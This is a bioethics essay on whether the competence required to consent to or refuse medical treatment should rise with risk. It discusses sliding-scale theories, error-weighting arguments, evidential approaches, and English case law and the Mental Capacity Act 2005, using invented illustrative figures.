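Pugh thinks procedural accounts of autonomy can explain why competence to decide differs from an acrobat's skill. On these accounts, people can autonomously make choices that harm them. Miriam, the Jehovah's Witness, might think about the transfusion with perfect clarity, refuse it, and die, and still have decided competently, whereas nobody would call an acrobat competent if she fell and broke her legs every time she performed. This defeats the analogy for anyone who thinks that competence is the ability to decide autonomously. It won't persuade Buchanan and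 Brock, who think that competence is also supposed to protect people.

The critics' main argument, which doesn't depend on the acrobat, is that supporters of the sliding scale must explain why risk matters to competence, because feelings about cases can't establish that it does. They see "no logical connection" that would make riskier choices require more ability. They grant, at least for the sake of argument, that harder decisions might require more. But people often face hard decisions between harmless options and easy decisions between dangerous ones, so this wouldn't support a link to risk. They also object to using a scale of risk to set a point on a scale of ability. If the risk of refusing a treatment rises from 10% to 20%, nothing about risk or ability seems to determine whether the bar for refusing it should rise by 5 points or by 15.

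It is too much to demand a logical connection between the risk of a decision and the level of competence it requires. A circus manager might let only her steadiest acrobats work without a net. The steadiness she requires doesn't follow logically from the absence of a net, and exactly where she draws the line will be somewhat arbitrary, but she obviously has a good reason for the rule. Buchanan and Brock have a similar reason for theirs, since they want to protect people from serious harm while leaving them free to run the rest of their lives.

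The critics can fairly say that the manager's rule is about whom to allow on the rope. Removing the net doesn't make the other acrobats any less skilled. Similarly, the danger Joe faces might be a reason not to let him decide, but it isn't a reason to think he is bad at deciding. This objection won't trouble anyone who, like Brock, uses "competent" to mean "entitled to decide". But the acrobat and cake examples were meant to persuade people who don't already use the word that way, and they will probably persuade few of them.

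Douglas agrees that Lawlor owes an explanation and offers a partial one, which concerns how demanding a test of competence should be rather than how much ability a person actually needs. Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker (2022) maintain their criticism in *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense*, a reply to an article by Gray, who had stressed how complicated decisions are and how many values they involve. They don't deny this, and their reply is fair, because complexity is a reason to assess someone's abilities carefully but doesn't by itself connect the ability required to the risk. They also use Gray's remarks about the quality of care to build an argument for the sliding scale on their opponents' behalf, and find it no more persuasive than the existing ones.

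### One threshold for the whole choice

A supporter of the sliding scale can also give up the asymmetry and keep the rest of the view. Den Hartogh does this by arguing from what it means to have authority. If a government has the authority to make traffic rules, people have to drive on whichever side of the road it picks. Likewise, if a patient has authority over her treatment, her answer counts because it is hers, whether she accepts or refuses. So nobody can have the authority to accept a treatment without the authority to refuse it.

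Den Hartogh concludes that Wicclair was right about the asymmetry, but that his objection refutes only one kind of sliding scale. A sliding scale can instead base the required level of competence on the risk of the choice as a whole, rather than the risk of the option the patient picks. Choosing between an operation and a 60% chance of death is serious whichever option the patient picks, and it may take more ability than choosing between two antibiotics.

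On the original scale, each of Joe's answers had its own threshold, with T(accept) at 30 and T(refuse) at 75. The revised scale has a single threshold, T(S), which rises with what is at stake in S, the whole set of options open to him. Because both answers share this threshold, he can't be competent to give one but not the other. One natural way to measure the stakes is the gap between the safest option and the most dangerous one, which for Joe is 58 percentage points. If that puts T(S) at 75, Joe's score of 60 is too low for either answer. If it puts T(S) at 55, he is competent to give either answer, and his doctors must accept a refusal.

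The difference shows when a patient changes his mind. Suppose T(S) is 75, and Joe refuses on Monday, scores 60, and agrees on Tuesday. On the original scale, his consent on Tuesday is enough, but on the revised scale he is still incompetent, and den Hartogh says the doctors would still need a representative's consent. The revised result seems more sensible in one way, since Joe hasn't become better at making decisions overnight. The starving man who kept changing his answer would also stay incompetent, instead of gaining and losing competence with each reply.

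But patients who agree to good treatment can now count as incompetent. Imagine 100 people who need Joe's operation, of whom 20 score between 30 and 75. Suppose 18 of those 20 would agree and 2 would refuse. Under the original scale, only the 2 who refuse lose the right to decide, whereas under the revised scale all 20 lose it, because consent and refusal are treated alike.

For most of the 18 this might mean only an extra signature, but for some it would mean more. Joe's sister might be hard to find, or she might distrust hospitals and refuse an operation that he wants and that would probably save his life. The doctors could challenge her decision, but that would take time, and they wouldn't have needed to on the original scale. They would also have to tell Joe that he isn't competent to make a decision that everyone in the room thinks he has made correctly.

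The revised scale looks even stranger when the option on offer is the risky one. In the version of the case where Joe's cancer is slow-growing, he is invited to join a dangerous drug trial and says no. If the trial puts T(S) at 75, he isn't competent to refuse, and a surrogate must decide. A decent surrogate would also refuse. Yet before the offer, nobody had any reason to question Joe's authority to go on living as he was, and he has lost that authority because researchers offered him something dangerous.

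Den Hartogh's remark that authority has limits suggests a way to reduce both drawbacks. A patient can sensibly trust her doctor about which medicine to take but stop trusting him when he warns her about earth rays. Similarly, a person may have the authority to choose among options A, B and C, even though A is plainly the best for him, but lack it when someone adds a much more harmful option D.

Suppose Joe could have surgery, radiotherapy or no treatment, and the two treatments are about equally good. With all three options available, the threshold is 75. If his sister, as his surrogate, rules out no treatment, much less is at stake in the remaining choice, and the threshold might fall to 50, which Joe meets. He would then have a real choice, though a smaller one than he wanted, and his doctors could truthfully tell him that his sister has decided he should have treatment but that he can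 choose which one.

Removing the dangerous option doesn't help when surgery is the only treatment, because that option is refusal, and without it there is nothing to choose between. In the trial case, it gives the same result as the original asymmetry, since Joe's refusal stands and his consent would have had no effect. Few people would object to this, but it suggests that the two scales differ more in description than in what they allow.

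Berens and Kim place the views of Graber and of Bolt and van Summeren close to den Hartogh's. Bolt and van Summeren wrote about weight-loss surgery for severely obese adolescents. Both the operation and the obesity can do serious harm, and doctors disagree about which is worse. Bolt and van Summeren's earlier research suggested that opponents of the surgery tend to doubt adolescents' competence to consent and to set stricter standards than its supporters do. The revised scale has an advantage here because it uses a single threshold, so the two sides need only agree that a lot is at stake, whereas separate thresholds for consent and refusal could let each side set the higher bar for the answer it dislikes.

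### Questions that only a refusal raises

In practice, few hospitals would notice the drawback of the revised scale. Den Hartogh says that the presumption of competence hides what his view implies. If Joe agrees at once, nobody assesses his competence, and he has the operation on his own consent. If he refuses, his competence is assessed, and the result applies to consent as well as refusal.

Some authors think that consent and refusal should differ only here. Berens and Kim attribute this view to David Checkland and to Daniel Brudney and Mark Siegler, none of whom wants the threshold itself to vary with risk. Checkland accepts an asymmetry when a doctor is deciding whether to go on presuming that someone is competent. Brudney and Siegler call the asymmetry justifiable and write that the greater the risk to a patient, "the more reason the physician has to think about capacity". They also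 provide a decision tree for doctors whose patients disagree with them.

Besides the risk, a doctor has another reason to ask questions after a refusal, which is that the refusal may be evidence of incompetence. Den Hartogh compares this to a person doing a calculation, where a right answer suggests that he can do it and a wrong one suggests, without proving, that he can't. Suppose that 5% of the patients who need Joe's operation are incompetent to decide about it, and that half of these would refuse, compared with 5% of the competent patients. Then about 2.7% of those who agree are incompetent, compared with about 34% of those who refuse. A doctor could therefore assess only the patients who refuse, among whom incompetence is far more common, while holding everyone to the same standard. She would still miss the half of the incompetent patients who agree.

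These numbers are invented, and even in this example about two-thirds of the people who refuse are competent, so a refusal justifies little more than a conversation. If confused patients tend to agree with their doctors, refusal might not be evidence of incompetence at all. And when a doctor already knows why a patient is refusing, as Miriam's surgeon does once she has told him about her faith, the refusal itself adds no further evidence about her competence.

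This removes the asymmetry for some patients and only moves it for others. The table compares the arrangements for Joe, who has a score of 60.

| Arrangement | Joe agrees | Joe refuses | Joe refuses, then agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, 30 to agree and 75 to refuse | His consent counts | His sister decides | His consent counts |
| One threshold of 75, everyone assessed | His sister decides | His sister decides | His sister decides |
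| One threshold of 75, only refusals assessed | His consent counts, unchecked | His sister decides | His sister decides |
| Fixed threshold of 50, only refusals assessed | His consent counts, unchecked | His refusal counts | His consent counts |

Under the last arrangement, which is roughly what Checkland and Brudney and Siegler have in mind, Joe has to go through an interview if he refuses, but the doctors must then do as he says. This removes most of what was wrong with the asymmetry for him, because he can either consent or refuse, and his doctors can sincerely ask which he wants.

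A man who scores 40, by contrast, is not competent either to consent to the operation or to refuse it. If he agrees, nobody assesses him and the operation goes ahead on his consent. If he refuses, an assessor finds him incompetent and a surrogate decides. For patients like him, the asymmetry has only moved from the standard of competence to the decision about whom to assess.

This may be acceptable, since the alternative is to assess everybody. When the treatment is good and a surrogate would certainly have agreed to it, the man who scores 40 loses little by having his consent accepted. He could lose a great deal by agreeing to the drug trial. Brudney and Siegler's reason for asking questions was the risk to the patient, not disagreement with the doctor, so it also applies to people who agree to the trial. A doctor who worries about competence only when patients refuse has misread that reason.

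## Should risk raise the ability required, or only the evidence of it?

Doctors usually have to act before they can be sure whether a patient is competent. If Joe refuses his operation and seems to know what he is doing, his surgeon may still have doubts and must decide how much doubt to accept. Someone who thinks Joe needs no more ability to refuse than to agree might still want the surgeon to be surer that Joe has that ability before letting him go home.

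### The true standard and the test

Douglas separates having an ability from showing it. The true standard of competence, as Douglas calls it, is the level of ability Joe actually needs to decide about surgery autonomously. Nobody can choose this level, because it depends on which theory of autonomy is correct and what that theory implies for Joe's decision. People do choose the test for competence, which is the level of ability Joe has to show before others treat his decision as autonomous. For example, a hospital could use the MacCAT-T, a structured interview about a treatment decision, and set different pass marks for patients who agree to treatment and patients who refuse it.

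(Calling the standard "true" doesn't mean that it is the same for every decision. Douglas leaves open whether it depends on the context.)

No official pass mark exists. According to *Neuroethics and treatment without consent*, Appelbaum and his colleagues, whose account of competence the interview follows, deliberately didn't set one, because graver decisions should require more ability. The paper's own research group did work out cut-off scores for a standardized test with three options, including doing nothing, and two facts for and two against each. But the group warns that these scores don't transfer easily to the more complicated choices real patients face.

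Douglas gives two reasons why assessors can be unsure whether a patient meets the true standard. They may not know how well the patient understands and reasons, since they can only go by what he says and does. They also don't know for certain which theory of autonomy is correct, so they can't be sure how much ability is enough. Any test will therefore misclassify some patients. Making it harder reduces the number of incompetent patients who pass (false positives) but increases the number of competent patients who fail (false negatives).

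### When one mistake costs more

Douglas thinks people setting the test should consider how bad each mistake is as well as how often it happens. Suppose Joe is incompetent but passes. If he has agreed to the operation, the mistake does little damage, because the surgeon removes the tumour, which is what a surrogate guided by Joe's interests would have wanted. If he has refused, the surgeon leaves the tumour, and Joe may die because of a decision that wasn't really his.

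This difference is typical because doctors mostly offer treatments that are good for their patients. Douglas points out that they have a duty to do so, and we can reasonably suppose that they usually comply and that their judgment is fairly reliable. So a false positive is usually worse when the patient refuses, which is a reason to make the test harder for refusals.

Berens and Kim found arguments from the balance of errors in seven of the 41 publications they reviewed, beginning with Drane. The formula and numbers that follow only illustrate what these arguments assume, and neither Douglas nor Pugh uses them.

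Let p be the probability that the patient is competent. Let H be the harm of honouring his choice if he is incompetent, and W the wrong of overriding it if he is competent. If the surgeon honours the choice, he makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)H. If he overrides it, he makes a mistake with probability p, and the expected cost is pW. Honouring the choice is better when

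(1 − p)H < pW, which is the same as p > H/(H + W).

Suppose W is always 10. When Joe agrees to the operation, honouring his choice can do little harm even if he is incompetent, so let H be 1. The surgeon should then act on Joe's consent if the chance that he is competent is above 1/11, or about 9%. For a treatment whose risks and benefits are closer to even, H might be 10, and the required chance is 50%. When Joe refuses the operation, H might be 90, and the surgeon has to be 90% sure that he is competent before acting on his refusal.

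These are levels of confidence, but they also affect how well Joe has to perform. Suppose the true standard is 50 on the invented scale of ability, an interview has a typical error of 10 points, the errors follow a bell curve, and the surgeon has no other evidence. To be 9% sure that Joe is above 50, the surgeon needs a measured score of about 37. To be 90% sure, he needs about 63. Joe's score of 60 is therefore enough for his consent but not for his refusal, even though both require the same ability.

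As with Ruth on the risk-evidence scale, better evidence of the same ability can reverse the result. If Joe scores 60 again on a longer assessment that cuts the typical error to 3 points, the required scores move to about 46 and 54, and his score meets both.

The argument can also make the test for consent stricter than the test for refusal. When researchers invite people to join a dangerous drug trial, it isn't because joining is best for them, so Douglas's reason for relaxing the test for consent doesn't apply. In Joe's trial, H would be high for consent and low for refusal.

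H also depends on the patient's values. Even if Miriam were slightly incompetent, letting her refuse blood would respect a faith she has lived by for twenty years, and what she cares about is part of what is good for her. With W at 10, lowering H from 90 to 5 lowers the required confidence from 90% to 33%. So a surgeon weighing the two errors shouldn't take H straight from a survival table.

### Overriding gets worse too

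The example kept W at 10 while H rose from 1 to 90. Pugh objects that Douglas doesn't acknowledge the wrong done by false negatives when patients refuse. If Joe is competent and the surgeon operates anyway, the surgeon cuts open a man who has autonomously refused permission. This can violate Joe's right over his body even if it saves his life. Pugh adds that the wrong of overriding people's decisions tends to grow with the stakes, because risky decisions often do more to determine whether their lives follow their own values. He gives the example of women who refuse interventions during childbirth.

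If W rises to 90 when Joe refuses, the required confidence is 90/(90 + 90), or 0.5 again. Overriding Joe's consent may also be less bad than the first example assumed, because his sister would probably authorize the operation and he would get what he asked for. If H and W are both 1 when he agrees and both 90 when he refuses, the surgeon needs the same confidence for each answer, and the argument for a harder test fails.

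Psychiatrists who assess these patients can feel both pressures at once. *Difficult Capacity Cases* quotes one as saying that in life-and-death cases you don't want to be "too coercive", but you also don't want to "let someone's life slip away".

Only the ratio of H to W matters in the formula. If both double, the required confidence stays the same. Douglas's argument therefore works only if the harm of honouring an incompetent choice grows faster than the wrong of overriding a competent one. Supporters of the sliding scale who appeal to a balance between welfare and self-determination need much the same assumption.

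Pugh's second charge seems too strong. He thinks that reasons to respect an autonomous choice take priority over reasons to protect the chooser's interests, and that treating false positives as worse than false negatives denies this priority. But Douglas's conclusion doesn't require false positives to be worse. Suppose W is 200 for either answer, so that wrongly overriding Joe is always much worse than wrongly honouring him. When H rises from 1 to 90, the required confidence still rises from about 0.005 to 0.31. So someone could accept Pugh's priority for autonomy and still use a harder test for refusals, though even that test would be fairly easy to pass.

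The priority claim also doesn't settle what to do when nobody knows whether the choice is autonomous. If any chance of overriding an autonomous choice outweighed any harm, the surgeon would have to honour the refusal of a man who was almost certainly delirious. Pugh doesn't seem to want that result, since he argues only that avoiding false positives shouldn't take priority over avoiding false negatives.

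Whether H grows faster than W probably varies from case to case. Joe could die if the surgeon wrongly honours his refusal, but if the surgeon wrongly overrides it, Joe will probably live, be angry, and make his later decisions himself, so H seems to grow faster in his case. But overriding someone can also do permanent damage, as when surgeons remove a limb that a competent patient wanted to keep, or transfuse a Witness who believes that receiving blood is worse than dying. The ratio probably does change with risk in some cases, though probably not as much as in the first example, where it went from one to ten to nine to one.

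### The same threshold with better evidence

Pugh thinks moving the pass mark is a crude way to prevent mistakes. Raising it reduces false positives only by producing more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. When both kinds of mistake are serious, doctors need a way to reduce both.

He proposes keeping the threshold constant and requiring better evidence as the stakes rise. Joe has to reach the same level of ability whether he agrees or refuses. If he agrees, an ordinary conversation may be enough to conclude that he has reached it. If he refuses, his doctors should investigate more thoroughly before concluding that he has or hasn't. Applying this to both conclusions matters because a rule that required better evidence only for a finding of *competence* would make it easy to override people whom nobody had examined properly.

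Pugh adapts a case from the official code of practice for England's Mental Capacity Act. Elliot recently agreed to move into a care home, after long discussions and on his daughter's recommendation. He has since fallen and broken his leg, and in hospital he tells the staff he doesn't want to go back to the home. The nurses worry that he doesn't understand the risks of living in his own house. He also seems depressed and confused, and they think this may be affecting his judgment.

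The staff could gather more evidence of Elliot's ability without changing how much ability he needs. They could send for a psychiatrist who specializes in old age. If she finds that Elliot is miserable about his leg rather than depressed, she may prevent a false negative. They could also ask his daughter what he has said about care homes over the years. If everything he now says contradicts what he told her, they have a reason to talk to him again, which may prevent a false positive. Medical or psychological tests could show more precisely how well he understands and uses information.

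The formula can also illustrate this view. Suppose the staff think there is a 70% chance that Elliot is competent, and that H and W are both 90. The required confidence is 0.5, so without more evidence they should let him go home, at an expected loss of 0.3 × 90, or 27. Suppose also that a thorough assessment would be right nine times in ten, whether or not he is competent. If the staff follow its result, the expected loss from a mistake falls to 9, a reduction of 18. If H and W were both 1, the required confidence would still be 0.5, but the assessment would reduce the expected loss by only 0.2. If assessing him involves a loss of 2 in staff time and distress, it is worth doing in the first case but not in the second.

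So the stakes can give doctors a strong reason to assess competence more carefully even when H and W grow at the same rate. Pugh's argument for requiring more evidence therefore still works under assumptions on which Douglas's argument for a harder test fails.

Thorough assessments have drawbacks, so Pugh doesn't recommend them for everyone. Assessing Elliot takes time that the psychiatrist could spend on another patient. Elliot has to sit through appointments, may not want anyone looking into his mind, and may find the scrutiny distressing. It could also make him trust his own judgment less, and some philosophers think that self-trust is part of autonomy. Roberts treats checking on people as itself an interference with their lives.

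There is no gold standard for competence, meaning no independently known right answer against which researchers could check assessments. Pugh accepts this but thinks we can still expect thorough assessments to be more accurate. If they weren't, he asks, why assess people at all instead of guessing? But a twenty-minute conversation could be far more accurate than a guess even if the three-hour examination that follows adds almost nothing. A longer examination also gives an anxious assessor more chances to find something wrong. In Elliot's case, the psychiatrist and the daughter would probably help, but as Pugh acknowledges, somebody has to find out which kinds of extra evidence help in general.

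A more practical difficulty is that better evidence may not settle the matter, or there may be no time to get it. Miriam is bleeding, and her surgeon can't wait for a psychiatrist. Advice to improve his evidence doesn't help him decide what to do in the next ten minutes. He needs a rule for acting on the evidence he has, so he must again either compare H with W or rely on a presumption that someone else chose.

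### What a refusal is evidence of

Douglas and Pugh both appeal to how bad mistakes would be. Graber (2021), in *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone*, tries to support risk-related standards while keeping the idea that one ability covers both consent and refusal. Graber derives the standards from the default assumption that patients are competent and the reasonable person standard, both already accepted in medical ethics. The reasonable person standard is based on what a reasonable person in the patient's position would think or want.

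One way to combine them is to start by assuming that Joe is competent, and to count an answer that few reasonable people would give as some evidence against that. In the earlier example of patients who need Joe's operation, a patient who agreed was about 97% likely to be competent, and one who refused was about 66% likely. If the surgeon always wants to be 90% sure, he can act on a consent at once but needs more evidence before he acts on a refusal. He requires the same ability and the same confidence for both answers, and he doesn't weigh Joe's welfare against Joe's autonomy.

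This also explains how the evidential approach can avoid asymmetrical competence. Evidence that Joe can't think properly about the operation bears on his competence to consent as well as to refuse. If he refuses on Monday and agrees on Tuesday, the surgeon can't ignore what Monday's refusal suggested. The surgeon might learn something new on Tuesday, such as that Joe has slept and his fever is down, but that would also count in favour of Joe's competence to refuse.

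This kind of argument is weak because it depends on how surprising a choice is, which isn't the same as how risky it is. Suppose 40% of competent patients with advanced cancer would refuse a last course of gruelling chemotherapy that might give them a few more months. If 5% of all such patients are incompetent and half of those refuse, a patient who refuses has about a 94% chance of being competent. Her surgeon therefore needs no more evidence, although her life may depend on the decision. A man who insists on eating his breakfast under the bed takes no risk, but his choice gives his nurses strong evidence about his competence. The evidential argument supports a link with risk only where reasonable people would avoid the risk, as nearly all of them would in the case of Joe's safe operation.

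### Counting the mistakes

Kim and Berens, who had earlier reviewed the 41 publications, reply in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (2023) to critics who think that higher risk should call for more scrutiny but not a higher threshold. They argue that a threshold that varies with risk is coherent, avoids paternalism, and serves the purpose of assessment better than a fixed one does.

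To compare fixed and variable thresholds, Kim and Berens imagine a scale from 0 (a coma) to 100 (perfect ability). People near 0 are obviously incompetent and people near 100 are obviously competent, with a zone of uncertainty between them. A fixed threshold has to ignore risk, so Kim and Berens put it in the middle. A variable threshold goes below the middle for a low-risk decision and above it for a high-risk one.

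When the risk is low, the fixed threshold fails more competent people, and the variable threshold passes more incompetent people. When the risk is high, the reverse is true. Because low-risk decisions are far more common, Kim and Berens conclude that the fixed threshold leads overall to more of the mistakes that critics of paternalism fear most, in which a competent person loses the right to decide.

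As an invented example, take 1,000 decisions by people in the zone of uncertainty, 900 of them low-risk and 100 high-risk. Suppose the middle threshold wrongly fails 10% and wrongly passes 10%, the low threshold wrongly fails 2% and wrongly passes 25%, and the high threshold wrongly fails 25% and wrongly passes 2%.

| Mistake | Fixed threshold | Variable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk: competent person fails | 90 | 18 |
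| Low risk: incompetent person passes | 90 | 225 |
| High risk: competent person fails | 10 | 25 |
| High risk: incompetent person passes | 10 | 2 |
| All mistakes | 200 | 270 |

The variable threshold produces more mistakes overall, but it wrongly fails only 43 people instead of 100, and most of its extra mistakes let someone make a harmless decision badly. If W is always 10, and H is 1 for low-risk decisions and 90 for high-risk ones, the weighted total of mistakes is 1,990 under the fixed threshold and 835 under the variable one.

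This result depends on W not rising with the stakes. If H and W are both 1 for low-risk decisions and both 90 for high-risk ones, the weighted errors total 1,980 under the fixed threshold and 2,673 under the variable one. The variable threshold does worse mainly because it wrongly overrides 25 people on high-risk decisions instead of 10. So a defence based on error rates needs the same assumption as Douglas's argument, and Pugh's objection applies to both.

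The count of low-risk mistakes may also overstate the advantage of the variable threshold. Hospitals presume that patients are competent and rarely assess anybody over a choice of antibiotic. Most of the 90 competent people who would fail the fixed threshold on a low-risk decision would never take the test, so they would keep their authority to decide under either system. And a supporter of a fixed threshold doesn't have to set it in the middle. Pugh would set it at the level of ability that autonomous decisions require, which could be lower.

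A hospital can also combine better evidence with either threshold. If thorough assessments halve the mistakes that the fixed threshold makes on high-risk decisions, from 10 of each kind to 5, the total weight of its mistakes falls from 1,980 to 1,080 when W rises with H, and from 1,990 to 1,490 when W stays at 10 (leaving out the cost of the assessments). In the second case the variable threshold still has a lower total, 835, which better assessments would reduce further. A hospital that believes H grows faster than W therefore has a reason to use both the variable threshold and better assessments.

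### Is an easier exam a lower standard?

All of this assumes that requiring more evidence differs from requiring more ability. Wicclair and Parker think the two differ in practice, but Wilks doubts it. Wilks compares checking people less closely to a teacher setting an easier exam, and argues that it is "in effect exactly the same as holding them to a lower standard".

Researchers can confuse requiring more evidence of ability with requiring more ability, without noticing. In a study of psychiatric in-patients quoted by Shipsides and colleagues, the researchers describe the sliding scale as requiring "greater evidence" of ability when risk is greater. In the next sentence, they liken this to the English legal idea that graver decisions need a greater *level* of competence.

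Pugh replies that the teacher needs some idea of what it is to have learnt the material before she can write an exam. If the questions are too easy, the exam will produce false positives, because students who haven't learnt the material will pass.

He develops the point with an imaginary pandemic. People become infectious at a viral load of 100, and the authorities have a perfectly accurate test that shows only whether someone's load is above 50. If they quarantine everyone who tests positive, they lock up some people with loads between 50 and 99 who couldn't have infected anybody, which may be unacceptable. Then the virus mutates, and a load of 50 is enough to infect others. The same people test positive on the same test, but now they are all infectious, so nobody is quarantined by mistake. Whether it is right to use the test therefore depends on the load needed to infect others, which the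 test's pass mark doesn't settle.

This answers the claim that there is only one standard. Wilks could still say that he was talking about effects. Two people with a load of 70 go into the same quarantine the day they test positive, whether or not either is infectious. Likewise, Joe loses the right to decide for himself if he scores 60 and the pass mark is 63, and it may make no difference to him that the true standard is only 50.

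But the effects differ later. If risk raises only the evidence required, Joe can ask for a longer assessment, and he passes if it confirms his score with a smaller error. If it turns out that he was competent all along, his doctors have wronged him by mistake and owe him an apology, whereas doctors who believe that refusing really requires 75 would owe him nothing.

The exam example also conflates two kinds of laxity. A teacher who sets easier questions passes more students, but one who sets the usual questions and marks them carelessly will pass some students who should fail and fail some who should pass, so careless marking isn't equivalent to a lower standard. Wilks's point has more force in hospitals, though, because patients are presumed competent unless an assessment shows otherwise. When doctors accept consent without assessing competence, all their mistakes are false positives, much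 as if the standard for consenting were close to zero.

The distinction between requiring more ability and requiring more evidence is less clear when assessors are unsure about the standard itself, which was Douglas's second kind of uncertainty. Suppose careful testing has shown that Joe's ability is exactly 60. His doctors are 70% confident that the true standard is 50 and 30% confident that it is 70. They are therefore only 70% sure that he is competent, and if refusing requires 90%, he fails. Another psychiatrist or another conversation with his sister can't help him, because his doctors have no doubts about his ability. As far as he can tell, they require more ability from people who refuse.

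Only progress in the theory of autonomy would reduce this uncertainty, and theories can err in both directions too. Pugh (2020) points out in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* that requirements that are too strict deny authority to some people whose decisions deserve respect, while requirements that are too weak give authority to harmful choices that aren't autonomous. Pugh's later article concludes that philosophers who write about risk should pay more attention to what autonomy requires and what counts as good evidence of it. That seems right, but Joe's surgeon has to act before those questions are settled, so a test that allows for doubts about the standard will sometimes work just like a sliding scale of ability.

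### Where the asymmetry ends up

The difference between agreeing and refusing arises at a different point on each of these views. The table shows a case in which Joe's measured score is 60, the true standard is 50 on every view except the first, and his doctors are sure about the standard.

| View | What changes when Joe refuses | Could better evidence of the same score help him? |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Brock; Lawlor | The ability he needs | No |
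| Douglas | The performance he has to show | Yes |
| Pugh | How thoroughly his doctors check | Yes |
| Graber | What his answer suggests about his competence | Yes |

A threshold that varies with risk, like the one Kim and Berens defend, belongs in the first row if each answer has its own risk. If the threshold depends on the stakes of the whole choice, as den Hartogh proposes, refusing doesn't change the ability Joe needs.

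Douglas can say that Pickering and his colleagues are right about the true standard and Lawlor is right about the test. In Lawlor's terms, Douglas defends an asymmetry in how carefully people test for competence. That description isn't quite exact, because a harder pass mark is different from a more careful examination. Under a harder pass mark, Joe's refusal can fail on the same interview that was good enough for his consent. Under Pugh's proposal, Joe's interview may be longer if he refuses, but he doesn't have to do any better in it than if he had agreed.

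Pugh's view gives doctors a strong reason to get better evidence when a decision is risky. But he recognizes that it doesn't by itself settle which choices they should offer, whether they should act on a particular consent or refusal, or what legal rights patients should have.

It does at least let Joe's surgeon make the same honest offer as the nurse in Wilks's hospital example, because either answer could still be binding. Under Douglas's harder test, the surgeon would sometimes have to add that Joe has done well enough to say yes but not yet well enough to say no. He could say that truthfully too, as long as he was prepared to assess Joe again.

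## What do courts and statutes require?

English judges endorsed the sliding scale in the 1990s, almost as bluntly as Drane had. Parliament later passed a statute on competence that doesn't mention it. The law is now closer to Pugh's position, with the same standard for consent and refusal and more investigation when more is at stake.

### The judges' version

In July 1992 a woman known to the courts as Miss T was in hospital with pneumonia after a car accident. She was 34 weeks pregnant, in severe pain, and taking a narcotic painkiller. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T had never joined the faith. After some time alone with her mother, she told a nurse, unprompted, that she didn't want a blood transfusion. That night, before a caesarean, she spent more time alone with her mother and then repeated the refusal. She asked whether the staff could use alternatives, such as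 sugar solutions. A doctor told her that they could, though these were less effective, and that a caesarean seldom led to a transfusion. She signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. By the time she needed blood, she was unconscious on a ventilator.

In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal upheld a trial judge's decision to allow a transfusion that Miss T had refused. The trial judge had found that she was competent to refuse, but that her refusal didn't cover an emergency in which she might die. Lord Donaldson, the senior judge on the appeal, also gave hospitals general guidance. He said that a competent adult may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent", but that doctors must consider whether the patient's competence matched the gravity of the choice: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

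That sentence describes a scale on which graver decisions require more ability, but the result didn't depend on it. Lord Donaldson thought there was plenty of evidence for finding that Miss T could not have made a binding decision that night, but he didn't need to make that finding. He was also writing about refusals and didn't say whether a patient needs less ability to accept a transfusion than to refuse one, so it isn't clear that he would have accepted the asymmetry. He added a separate rule, about evidence rather than ability, that doubts about whether a patient has really exercised the right to choose should count in favour of preserving life.

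Five years later the same court heard the appeal of Miss MB, who was 40 weeks pregnant with a baby lying feet first. Her doctors put the risk to the baby from a vaginal birth at 50%, with little physical danger to her. She wanted a caesarean and signed the consent form more than once, but she was terrified of needles. She agreed to have the anaesthetic by mask instead, then pushed the mask away on the operating table. After a late-night hearing, the judges ruled that the doctors could go ahead. The next day she signed again, cooperated fully, and had a healthy boy.

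In the Court of Appeal's *Re MB* (1997), Elizabeth Butler-Sloss wrote that the graver a decision's consequences, the "commensurately greater" the competence it requires. It is hard to tell how this applied to Miss MB, who the judges noted had accepted surgery and refused only the needle. Her decision was trivial if judged by what she refused, but very serious if judged by what might follow. The judges didn't have to choose between these measures, because they found that her panic left her unable to make any decision at all, which means she would also have failed a standard that didn't vary with the consequences.

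The judges in *Re MB* were more critical of an earlier decision about a woman in labour who said she would rather die than have another caesarean. Her obstetrician thought she was competent. The trial judge, who had very little time, decided that someone who could talk that way about her own death wasn't able to make a valid decision about even the most trivial thing. The judges questioned whether he had the evidence for this. His reasoning is close to an outcome test, since he inferred her incompetence largely from her choice.

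A patient could still meet the highest standard. In 2002 Butler-Sloss decided a case much like Ruth's. Ms B, who was paralysed from the neck down, wanted her doctors to switch off her ventilator. Butler-Sloss found her competent and ruled that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully.

### From greater ability to more information

The Law Commission, which proposes reforms to English law, considered Lord Donaldson's sentence while planning a statute on competence. Shipsides and colleagues trace its thinking through two consultation papers from 1993. In the first, the Commission proposed that people should need to understand a decision only "in broad terms", and thought this consistent with requiring more understanding for graver decisions. In the second, it had "some difficulty with the idea" of a greater capacity. It reasoned that a serious decision may involve more information, or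 more significant information, but that a broad understanding of it should still be enough.

The two views differ on how well Joe, who will probably die without his operation, must understand the danger of refusing it. On Lord Donaldson's view, he may have to understand that danger better than a man choosing a cough medicine has to understand the danger of drowsiness. On the Commission's later view, both men need a broad understanding of the facts that matter, and the only difference is that Joe has a more alarming fact to understand.

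The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test of competence for England and Wales, which has been fully in force since October 2007. A person lacks competence if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Retaining the information for a short time may be enough. He counts as understanding it if he can follow an explanation suited to him, perhaps in simple language or with pictures. Others must presume that he is competent, and may not treat him as incompetent merely because his decision is unwise.

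The Act does not require more of these abilities for more serious decisions. But under section 3(4), relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of "deciding one way or another" or of not deciding. Most of the argument about risk in English law depends on those words.

Many people still read the old rule into the new statute. A text from the Royal College of Anaesthetists explains that competence under the Act is specific to each decision, then says that more important decisions need a higher level of competence. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a fixed standard can also be applied to each decision separately.

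### One standard of proof

The Law Commission rejected a sliding scale for the level of ability that competence requires. For evidence, it recommended the ordinary civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, under which a court accepts a fact if it is more likely than not. But it believed, as many judges then did, that this standard was flexible and that graver consequences called for stronger proof. Applied to competence, this would presumably have protected patients like Joe, because the Act places the burden of proof on whoever claims that a patient is incompetent.

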